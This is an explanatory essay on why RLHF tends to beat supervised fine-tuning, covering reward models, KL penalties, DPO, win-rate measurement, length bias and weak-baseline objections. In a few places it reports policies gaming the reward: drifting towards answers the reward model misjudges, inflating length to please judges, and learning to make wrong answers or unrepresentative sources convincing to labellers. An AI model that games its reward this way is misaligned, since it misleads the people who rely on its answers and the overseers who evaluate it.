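# Rival explanations for why reinforcement learning from feedback beats supervised fine-tuning

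## What changes between supervised fine-tuning and learning from feedback

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model is fluent and holds a good deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on far less data to turn it into an assistant.

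Two methods dominate this second stage. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge model-written answers and the model learns to produce answers they would rate highly. RLHF normally follows SFT. OpenAI compared the two on summaries in 2020 and on general instructions in 2022, and both times people clearly preferred the RLHF models' answers.

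The usual explanation is that people judge answers better than they write them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make a weaker claim in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians: people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. The two methods also differ in whose answers they train on, how they use bad answers, how the training objective scores an answer and how many prompts they can draw on. Any of these differences could produce the gap, so this section first sets out what each method does.

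### Imitating demonstrations

Call the model under training the policy. For each prompt x it defines a probability π(y | x) for every possible answer y. A demonstration is an answer, usually written by a person, for the policy to imitate. An answer is a sequence of tokens y₁ … y_T, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT minimises the negative logarithm of that product:

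L_SFT = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning runs the demonstration through the model and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each actual next token. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. At every position, the model conditions on the demonstrator's earlier tokens and never on its own.

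In supervised fine-tuning, each token's contribution to the loss depends on how unexpected the token was, regardless of its importance. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, objected that this loss does not distinguish a made-up fact from an arbitrary choice among synonyms, and that it pulls the policy towards every demonstration in the data, including careless ones. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that their supervised models' loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after one pass through the data, while human ratings kept improving with further passes, and they settled on sixteen passes.

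### Turning comparisons into a score

A comparison is a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. To turn such choices into something a policy can train on, researchers borrow a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a number r, and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference:

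P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, and both OpenAI teams set it so that the human-written answers averaged zero. The formula also assumes one common scale of quality. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider that unreasonable for data pooled across raters, though they adopt it for most of their analysis, as nearly everyone does. The labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

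A reward model is a language model that does this scoring. Engineers take an existing model, replace the final layer (which outputs next-token probabilities) with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the collected pairs, where r is the score the model gives to a prompt and complete answer. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, such models predicted labellers' choices 72.4% of the time for labellers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of the time for labellers who had not.

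### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The reward model now stands in for the labellers. Training draws a prompt, samples an answer from the policy and has the reward model score it; an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of answers that scored worse, with a limit on the size of each change. The prompts need no labels, so this can go on for as long as there is money for computing. The objective is

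J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second penalizes moving away from π₀, the starting model, which is normally an SFT model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Without a penalty, the policy tends to drift towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties. Labellers judged the summaries better after light optimisation but worse after heavier optimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

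Best-of-n is a much cruder way to use the same reward model, and it needs no further training. It samples n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its distance from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.2 for n = 512; the main RLHF policies of Stiennon and colleagues ended up 14 and 18 away. They report that labellers rated best-of-n and PPO answers about equally when the average reward was the same. This suggests that, at least for summaries, the choice of algorithm mattered less than the scores it optimised.

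### Training on comparisons directly

The objective J has a known best solution. If the policy could take any form whatever, the optimum would be

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: start from the old model and multiply up the answers with high scores. If two answers start out equally likely, one scores 1 higher and β = 1, their probabilities end in the ratio 73 to 27.

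Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns this equation around, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describe. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula, and Z cancels, since both answers share a prompt:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

This formula no longer contains the reward model, only the policy. Training adjusts the policy so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Swamy and colleagues describe the procedure as essentially classification over whole answers.

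DPO in this form is *offline preference training*, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons and never samples an answer. *Online preference training* trains the policy on its own fresh samples, scored by a reward model, as PPO does. An engineer can also run DPO online by sampling two answers from the policy, using the reward model to choose the better one, and training on that pair.

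### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between distributions p and q is KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when p and q are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. There are therefore two divergences between a target distribution and a policy, the forward KL(target ‖ policy) and the reverse KL(policy ‖ target).

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B.

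| Target's probabilities | Policy's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | A 99%, B 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| A 99%, B 1% | A 50%, B 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the first row, the policy almost never gives answer B, which the target gives half the time. Forward KL is large here and grows without limit as the policy's probability for B goes to zero, while reverse KL never exceeds 0.69. In the second row, the policy gives half the time an answer that the target almost never gives, and reverse KL is larger. This is why forward KL is commonly called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

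The forward and reverse KL also produce different training steps. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per answer, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. In the second row, one step of gradient descent on the reverse KL lowers the bad answer's number by 1.15 times the learning rate, compared with 0.49 times for the forward KL. In the first row, a reverse KL step raises the neglected answer's number by only 0.045 times the learning rate, compared with 0.49 times. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives a more general analysis consistent with this, in which reverse KL aggressively removes probability from answers that are unlikely under the target.

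SFT minimises a forward KL, because its loss averaged over demonstrations equals KL(demonstrators ‖ policy) plus a constant. RLHF minimises a reverse KL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) shows that substituting the expression for r above into J gives −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z.

Forward and reverse KL both reach zero when the policy matches the target. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) therefore asks why SFT should do worse, and answers that good assistants need to concentrate on a few high-reward answers, which reverse KL encourages. This matters only if the policy stops short of the target, as it always does in real training because of limited capacity, limited data or early stopping. The derivations also use a single target π* for both procedures, but in practice SFT aims to match the people who wrote the demonstrations, while RLHF aims at a reweighted version of its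 own starting model. An experiment in which RLHF beats SFT therefore can't credit the direction of the KL unless both procedures had the same target.

### The results that made the puzzle

Stiennon and colleagues worked with Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. They fine-tuned models on a filtered set of 123,169 posts, holding out about 5% for validation. They then collected 64,832 comparisons from paid labellers and trained policies with PPO on a million sampled summaries. Reinforcement learning needs no reference summary, so they could use the larger set of 287,790 posts for this step.

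Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. If the Bradley–Terry model of preferences holds, the small feedback model would beat the large supervised one in about two comparisons out of three. A perfect imitator of the Reddit authors would score 50%, so the feedback model did better than its demonstrations. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the top score to 45% of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, 20% from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the originals. Part of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries.

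The experiment has a large gap, as the paper points out. The researchers spent thousands of labeller hours on comparisons and none on better demonstrations, because a matching set would have cost too much. The demonstrators were Reddit users with no stake in the project, while the judges were paid, trained and in regular contact with the researchers. So the study compares good judgements with rather casual writing.

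Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions, with a team of about 40 contractors. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and named the results InstructGPT. The SFT data contained 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations. The comparison data contained 33,207 prompts, each with a ranking of several answers, which gave an order of magnitude more pairs than prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 unlabeled prompts and sampled 256,000 answers to them. They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size.

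Labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model in 73.4 ± 2% of comparisons on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest version to plain GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data ranked the models similarly.

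This baseline had demonstrations written by selected contractors, which answers part of the objection to the summarisation study, but the comparison has other confounds. Contractors wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, whereas all the prompts for reinforcement learning and testing came from customers. The SFT baseline was trained for sixteen passes over the demonstrations, while the SFT model from which reinforcement learning began had two, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. Training the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 60 for the RLHF model. The baseline did benefit from the preference comparisons in one way, however, because the team selected its SFT models by reward-model score.

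### The candidate causes

The table lists the differences between the two procedures, with offline preference training in the middle column because it shares some features with each.

| | SFT | Offline preference training (DPO) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the answers | People | Usually earlier models; the set stays fixed | The policy itself, during training |
| What people supply | Whole answers | Choices between answers | Choices, which train a reward model |
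| Bad answers | No use of them as such | One in every pair; training pushes it down relative to the other | Low-scoring samples lose probability |
| Unit that the loss scores | Each token | A pair of whole answers | A whole answer |
| Usable prompts | Those with a demonstration | Those with a comparison | Any prompt, labelled or not |
| KL direction | Forward, from the demonstrators | Forward, from the observed choices | Reverse, to the reweighted starting model |

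Each row is a possible cause of the gap. The first suggests that the advantage may come from training a model on text it could have written itself. The model then avoids learning to imitate facts it does not know, and avoids having to continue its own text in use after training only on other people's. The second suggests that people can recognize good answers that they cannot easily write. The third suggests that a policy needs to learn what to avoid, and the fourth that a loss on single tokens puts too much weight on the wrong words. The fifth is a difference in quantity.

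The *offline step* goes from the left column to the middle one, and the *online step* goes from the middle to the right. The gap between SFT and RLHF is the sum of the two steps when measured as differences in Bradley–Terry scores, but win rates do not add. Two modest steps could therefore make up a large gap. Under this model, if one policy beats SFT 62% of the time and a second policy beats the first 62% of the time, the second beats SFT about 73% of the time, which happens to be the InstructGPT figure.

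The possible causes are not spread evenly across the offline and online steps. People's ability to judge answers better than they write them can help only in the offline step, because DPO and RLHF can learn from the same comparisons. The same is true of the lower cost of collecting comparisons and the change from scoring tokens to scoring whole answers. Training on bad answers also begins in the offline step, but the online step replaces an earlier model's mistakes with the policy's current ones. The online step also adds fresh sampling, a separate reward model, unlabeled prompts and a reverse KL. Training on model-written answers begins in the offline step and becomes complete in the online step.

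The online step is the more puzzling of the two because, as Swamy and colleagues observe, a reward model cannot contain more information about the labellers than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none. They also prove that under idealised conditions the offline and online procedures arrive at the same policy. Yet they cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which online training wins, and note that the developers of the most capable models almost always choose it. The size of the gain from online training has been in dispute, since *Direct Preference Optimization* reported in 2023 that DPO matched or outperformed RLHF with PPO.

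An experiment on one step doesn't measure the effect of the other. Swamy and colleagues compare offline and online training on the summarisation task, using the DPO loss and the same comparisons for both. This isolates the effect of training online, but it doesn't test whether people judge better than they write. Comparing SFT with offline DPO doesn't measure the effect of training online. The 2020 and 2022 studies measured both steps at once, with no offline policy in between, so their win rates show the size of the whole gap but not how much each step contributes.

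## How the advantage is measured and what inflates it

Researchers usually report the advantage of learning from feedback as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge may be a person or a strong language model, which is far cheaper. The measured advantage therefore depends on the judge's preferences and on which supervised fine-tuned model the researchers chose as the baseline.

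### Win rates and the same-judge problem

AlpacaEval, a common automatic benchmark, has 805 instructions. The policy under test and a fixed opponent both answer each one, and a judge model gives the probability that the policy's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means the two are evenly matched. The version in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. The paper checks the benchmark against Chatbot Arena, a website where users give an instruction to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

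The same gain in win rate can reflect different amounts of improvement, depending on the starting rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that rises from 50% to 60% against a common opponent would beat its old version 60% of the time, but one that rises from 80% to 90% would do so 69% of the time. Win rates also ignore how much better or worse each answer is, so a policy that gives slightly better answers to nine prompts in ten and a disastrous answer to the tenth scores 90%.

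A harder problem arises when the same kind of judge supplies both the training signal and the grade. If GPT-4 chooses between answers during training and later grades the results, its biases inflate the measured advantage, because feedback training teaches the policy to satisfy them and the SFT baseline gets no such training. A higher win rate then shows that the optimisation worked, but not necessarily that the answers improved. *Preference Leakage* (2025) treats this overlap between training data and judge as a form of contamination, and reports that it is widespread and hard for judge models to detect. Human evaluation has the same weakness when one pool of labellers does both jobs, which is why the InstructGPT team also used labellers who had supplied no training data. A policy can also learn to make wrong answers convincing to people.

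Judge models also favour their own answers. When Dubois and colleagues compared Mistral Large with a GPT-4 preview model, Mistral Large won 32.7% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% when it judged itself. All three judges still ranked the five models tested in the same order, so in this small test the bias affected only the size of the gaps between them.

### How much of the gain is length

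RLHF tends to make answers longer, and judges often like longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *A Long Way to Go* by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: 19,600 human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, with one reply in each pair deliberately made worse through prompting (RLCD).

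"A Long Way to Go" measures how much of the rise in reward from SFT to PPO remains among answers of similar length. It sorts the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compares SFT with PPO inside each bin. About 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is rough because few SFT and PPO answers there had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the WebGPT gain remained.

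They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared each policy with SFT on 500 prompts per task. The table gives average length in tokens and win rate against SFT.

| Task | SFT | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length-only reward | Longest of 8 SFT samples |
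|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230, 58% | 118, 56% | 141, 48% |
| Stack | 203 | 257, 58% | 252, 59% | 249, 57% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94, 63% | 98, 64% | 117, 52% |

The length rule came within two points of the learned reward model on every task. This reflects poorly on the reward models, which had tens of thousands of comparisons to learn from, but it is weaker evidence that the judges simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy wrote only 18 tokens more than SFT and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight SFT samples was even longer and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty contributed to the policy's win rate, since it discourages repetitive padding and may push the policy towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

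The comparisons favoured longer answers only mildly. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the recorded choice 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models favoured length much more strongly, with scores that correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72 among eight answers to one prompt. Balancing the data by length helped on one task, Stack, where the resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than SFT's, and beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD it made the policy worse.

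### Correcting the grade

Dubois and colleagues left training alone and corrected the score. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(policy preferred) = sigmoid(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γₓ)

Here θ is the policy's general strength, Δ is the difference in length between its answer and the opponent's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x. The coefficients φ and ψ measure how much length and difficulty matter for this policy. Dropping the middle term gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the judge would have preferred the policy's answer if both answers had been equally long.

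Correcting for length removes much of the room for gaming. The GPT-4 preview model's raw win rate against itself without added instructions was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. With the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Over 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though a bootstrap test gave the improvement a p-value of 0.07.

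Open models trained with feedback lost the most places after the correction for answer length. On the leaderboard of March 2024, a Mistral model tuned with DPO and sampled best-of-16 scored 34.9%, above Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and Claude 40.4%. The method assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, but a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more.

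Length bias is less uniform in measurements from 2025 and 2026. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three favoured the expanded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and a Claude model leaned slightly towards the shorter one. All five preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found similar variation among five reward models on school mathematics problems. Four were better at picking the correct solution when it was the short one (75% to 85% accuracy) than when it was the long one (56% to 71%). The fifth, a DeBERTa model, had the older bias towards length, with 49.5% accuracy when the correct solution was short and 83.7% when it was long. Applying the same length penalty to every reward model would therefore reduce the bias in some and worsen it in others.

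Length control can also raise or lower a policy's win rate. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), it raised the win rate of a Llama 3 policy trained with DPO from 39.5% to 41.8% and lowered that of a Gemma 2 policy from 70.4% to 66.9%, although the two policies' answers had almost the same average length. Longer responses don't necessarily exploit a judge's bias toward length, either. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that an open Nvidia model's responses lengthened quickly during RLHF, but mostly in its preliminary reasoning, which the reward model did not score.

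### The weak-baseline objection

A feedback-trained policy can also look good because the SFT model it is compared with was trained on answers from a weaker model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) made this case for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a strong language model replaces the human labellers. In the open-source recipes of the time, GPT-3.5 had typically written the answers for SFT, and the stronger GPT-4 chose between answers in the feedback stage. An improvement after the feedback stage might therefore come only from the switch to GPT-4.

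To separate the two, the researchers gave strong models three roles: a teacher writes answers for SFT, a critic chooses between answers, and an evaluator grades the final policies. The prompts were about 46,000 single instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5. In the RLAIF arm, a base model received SFT on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%, with one answer in each pair from the teacher and one from the SFT model. In the SFT arm, the base model trained on the teacher's answers to every prompt. Splitting the prompts puts RLAIF at little disadvantage, because SFT on all of them was barely better than SFT on a tenth. The critic and evaluator were the same model with the same instructions, which ought to favour RLAIF. The researchers repeated the comparison on base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek.

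When GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers and GPT-4 or Claude acted as critic, RLAIF beat SFT, often by more than 10 points of win rate, though the gain was far smaller for Llama 7B with GPT-4's feedback. SFT on the critic's own answers, however, matched or beat this RLAIF policy for every base model, whether the critic was GPT-4 or Claude. When GPT-4 also wrote the SFT answers used in RLAIF, the feedback stage added little or nothing.

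A toy problem shows how this can happen. A policy chooses among 100 actions. The teacher's choices cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. SFT on 500,000 of the teacher's choices yields a higher expected reward than feedback on 500,000 pairs of the student's choices, because the student rarely samples an action good enough to reinforce. Feedback could overtake SFT if the student sampled actions better than the teacher's.

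Sharma and colleagues used DPO on fixed pairs, so they tested only the offline step. GPT-4 both wrote the strong SFT answers and graded the policies trained to imitate them, so a bias toward its own style could have raised the SFT arm's scores. The results also depended on the base model, so a gain measured on one may not carry over to another. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% when trained on preferences over its own samples and 68.5% when trained on preferences over Llama 7B's, while Llama 7B stayed below 48% with either set.

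The objection that the supervised baseline was weak applies only if a better teacher was available, and often none is. The InstructGPT team had no stronger model to supply answers, and neither does a developer whose policy already writes better than any available teacher. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their finding to human feedback. Writing a detailed answer is demanding, and people may lack the knowledge or incentive to do it well yet still prefer a detailed answer. Language models, by contrast, can often write answers better than they can judge them, and a comparison may take more computing than an answer because the judge has to read both candidates. If people's demonstrations fall short of the answers those same people prefer, the weak baseline is part of what needs explaining rather than a flaw in the experiment.

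The objection has since spread to reinforcement learning in general. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that many reported weaknesses of SFT come from narrow training data, and that with suitable data plain SFT generalises at least as well as reinforcement learning.

### Gains that remain

Some gains remain after controlling for length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark judged by a model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that penalises length relative to other answers to the same prompt kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), removing the effects of length and formatting from the grade lowered the win rates of policies trained on open-ended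 prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points without changing their ranking. Both experiments measure gains over the model before reinforcement learning. They show that reinforcement learning adds something besides length, but an SFT model trained on the same data might have gained too.

When a task has checkable answers, the judge's taste cannot affect the score. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compares SFT and reinforcement learning on the same 128 problems, with the same worked solutions from a teacher model. SFT on the full solutions raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 3.0 points. Two reinforcement learning methods, which gradually withdrew the teacher's solution until the model had to find its own, raised it by 9.0 and 10.5 points. Unlike SFT, however, the reinforcement learning methods received a signal of whether each attempt was right.

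*RLSR* (2025) comes closer to equal information because its reward comes from the SFT dataset, scoring a policy's answer by how close its meaning is to that of the reference answer. The method beat SFT on the same data on 12 and 16 of 18 benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, depending on the dataset, and on 13 and 9 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. If each benchmark were a coin flip, the method would win at least 12 of 18 about one time in eight, so only the larger counts are strong evidence of an advantage.

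Reinforcement learning does not always beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on tasks with checkable answers. On mathematics problems with images, *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found SFT about 2% ahead on weaker base models, which seldom produced a correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning was ahead on stronger base models. SFT also did better when training data were scarce.

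Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO using the same starting model, hyperparameters and number of training steps, and GPT-4o preferred the online policies. To rule out that the policies had merely learned to match GPT-4o's preferences, they also computed the training objective, which needs no judge. It combines how well the policy's probabilities predict the human choices with a penalty for distance from the starting model. Adding a round of online training after offline DPO improved this objective too, without any new human data. In another experiment, they used ROUGE-L, a formula that measures a summary's word overlap with a reference, both to label the training pairs and to grade the results. Online training gained nothing over offline training in that experiment, so using the same judge for training and grading doesn't guarantee that online training wins.

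### What a fair comparison holds fixed

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the sequence that typically gets the best reported results when a reliable reward model is available. A policy that beats the SFT model it started from shows only that more training helped. To credit the feedback, researchers need a comparison that keeps these things equal:

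- The source of supervision: if a strong model or expert judges the answers, the same model or expert should write the answers for SFT.
- The prompts, the labelling budget, the computing and the effort spent on tuning each method.
- The starting model, with the comparison repeated on several of them.
- The length and formatting of answers, through limits in training or a correction to the grade, with the raw figure reported beside it.
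- The grader, which should have supplied none of the training signal to either method, or else a test with checkable answers.

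## People may judge answers better than they write them

Even a fair comparison, with the same people writing the demonstrations and judging the answers, could leave feedback training ahead, because those people may judge better than they write. The argument has four steps:

1. A policy that imitates demonstrations ends up about as good as the people who wrote them.
2. People can recognise an answer that is better than any they could write.
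3. The policy sometimes produces such an answer.
4. Training on people's choices makes such answers more frequent, so the policy can overtake the writers.

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert says that people, and the AI models that supervise data collection, can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. He calls this a core intuition for why comparisons work so well, but gives no measurements. The argument above only requires the claim to be true of people. It is a separate question whether a model learns to score answers more easily than it learns to write them, and this could be true even if people wrote answers as well as they judged them.

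### How firm the ceiling is

As with the Reddit authors, a model that perfectly imitated its demonstrators would write like one of them picked at random, so it would win half of its comparisons with real demonstrations. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, puts the limit of imitation higher, at the writing ability of the most skilled annotators. But a model that imitates all the annotators writes like the best one only some of the time.

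In practice, a model trained to imitate people can perform well below them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web and citing what it found. One pool of contractors supplied both the roughly 6,000 demonstrations and the roughly 21,500 comparisons of model answers. The strongest system was the SFT model with best-of-64 sampling. Labellers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the plain SFT model's 68% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, those are leads of 0.24 and 0.75, so the plain SFT model was 0.51 below the demonstrators and would lose to them about 63% of the time.

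Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the policy's score by only about 0.13 on the same scale, so if that rate held, the SFT model would have needed about sixteen times as many to match the demonstrators. A policy trained with PPO against the same kind of reward model beat the SFT model 58% of the time, a lead of 0.32, so by this arithmetic it was still slightly behind the demonstrators. Using feedback produced better answers than the demonstrators wrote when the team picked the best of many samples, but probably not otherwise. Nakano and colleagues also warn that carefully tuning the SFT baseline closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and reinforcement learning.

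An imitator can also outperform its demonstrators without any feedback. Nakano and colleagues concede that imitation alone might win more than half of comparisons with the demonstrators by producing a less noisy policy. Suppose 70% of writers get some fact right. A perfect imitator that samples at random gets it right 70% of the time, but one that always gives its most probable answer gets it right every time. Always giving the most probable answer also makes the policy reliably wrong wherever most writers share a misconception. A win rate slightly above 50% against the demonstrators is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything from judges that it couldn't have learned from the writers.

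### How consistently people compare

The Llama 2 team first preferred supervised data, because a written answer carries more information than a choice, but they changed their minds during the project. They report that even proficient annotators' answers vary significantly, and that a model fine-tuned on those answers learns the poor ones along with the good. They think people are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two answers. They add that people can give useful feedback on answers beyond their own writing ability, much as someone who can't paint can still criticise a painting. The team bases this on experience and gives no figures for how consistent their annotators were at the two tasks.

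Stiennon and colleagues estimated that their labellers agreed with one another 73 ± 3% of the time when comparing summaries, and WebGPT's labellers also agreed 73% of the time when comparing answers. Agreement in the summary study depended heavily on the pair. The researchers themselves agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from one RLHF policy, and about 80% when one was a random sample from a weak supervised model and the other was the human reference. When they discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues from such results that agreement mostly reflects the difference in quality between the two answers. If so, a high rate may mean only that the pairs were easy to judge.

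Experts who score several texts on one scale can agree more closely. For *RAVEL* (2026), a benchmark of model writing, 36 people trained in writing scored sets of nine model-written texts, with two annotators for each text. Their scores correlated at 0.87.

These studies don't show that people judge better than they write, because none of them measured the annotators' writing on the same scale. Agreement between annotators doesn't show that their judgments are accurate either, since annotators who all like long answers will agree whether or not the long answers are better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a preference typically has no true label, because two annotators can legitimately want different things.

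How hard it is to judge also depends on how the task is set up. Nakano and colleagues had their model, WebGPT, cite its sources. They asked labellers only whether each claim was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge, because they thought researching the facts would be difficult and subjective. WebGPT's answers were easy to judge largely because of this design. The team acknowledges that it also rewards the model for picking sources that labellers will find convincing, even if those sources do not represent the evidence fairly.

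### Whether people prefer answers they could not have written

Raters often prefer a model's text to a person's. They preferred the summaries written by Stiennon and colleagues' model to the Reddit authors' own. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared model answers with matched answers that people had posted on a platform. They found the plain model answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but still preferred them in 60.4%. Both questions appeared on one screen, which may have influenced the results. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that raters tended to prefer scientific passages that a model had rewritten, especially for clarity and excitement, but preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases.

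These results support the third step of the argument, that models sometimes produce answers people like better than human ones. They provide little evidence about the second step, because the people who preferred the model's text had not written the human text it was compared with, and were not asked to write their own. In the scientific study, a human author had also supplied the content that the model polished.

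Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had the same people write and judge. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate programmes in creative writing, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Kazuo Ishiguro or Marilynne Robinson. The writers chose which authors to imitate, received $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three language models followed the same instructions, with twenty sample passages in the prompt. The 28 writers then judged pairs of passages on the same content, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work. Three writers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Another 131 readers without creative writing training judged the same pairs, five to a pair.

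The trained writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models worked from the prompt alone. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, the writers preferred the model's passage in 62.2% of pairs for quality and in 81.1% for closeness to the author's style.

This is fairly direct evidence that people can prefer writing that is better than what they produced themselves. The writers had as much time as they liked, but as a group they still chose the model's version more often than a colleague's. Because they never judged their own passages, the study can compare writing with judgement only for the group, not for each person. The passages were also imitations of other authors, so they may not show these writers at their best.

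However, the way the model improved fits poorly with the usual explanation of RLHF. It improved through supervised fine-tuning on the work of better writers, without using anyone's comparisons. Changing the demonstrators raised the limit on what imitation could achieve, and for this task a developer could buy better demonstrations for the price of some e-books. The researchers left the original writers' passages out of the contest because judges might have known them or looked them up, so the study can't show whether the model had surpassed the writers it was trained on.

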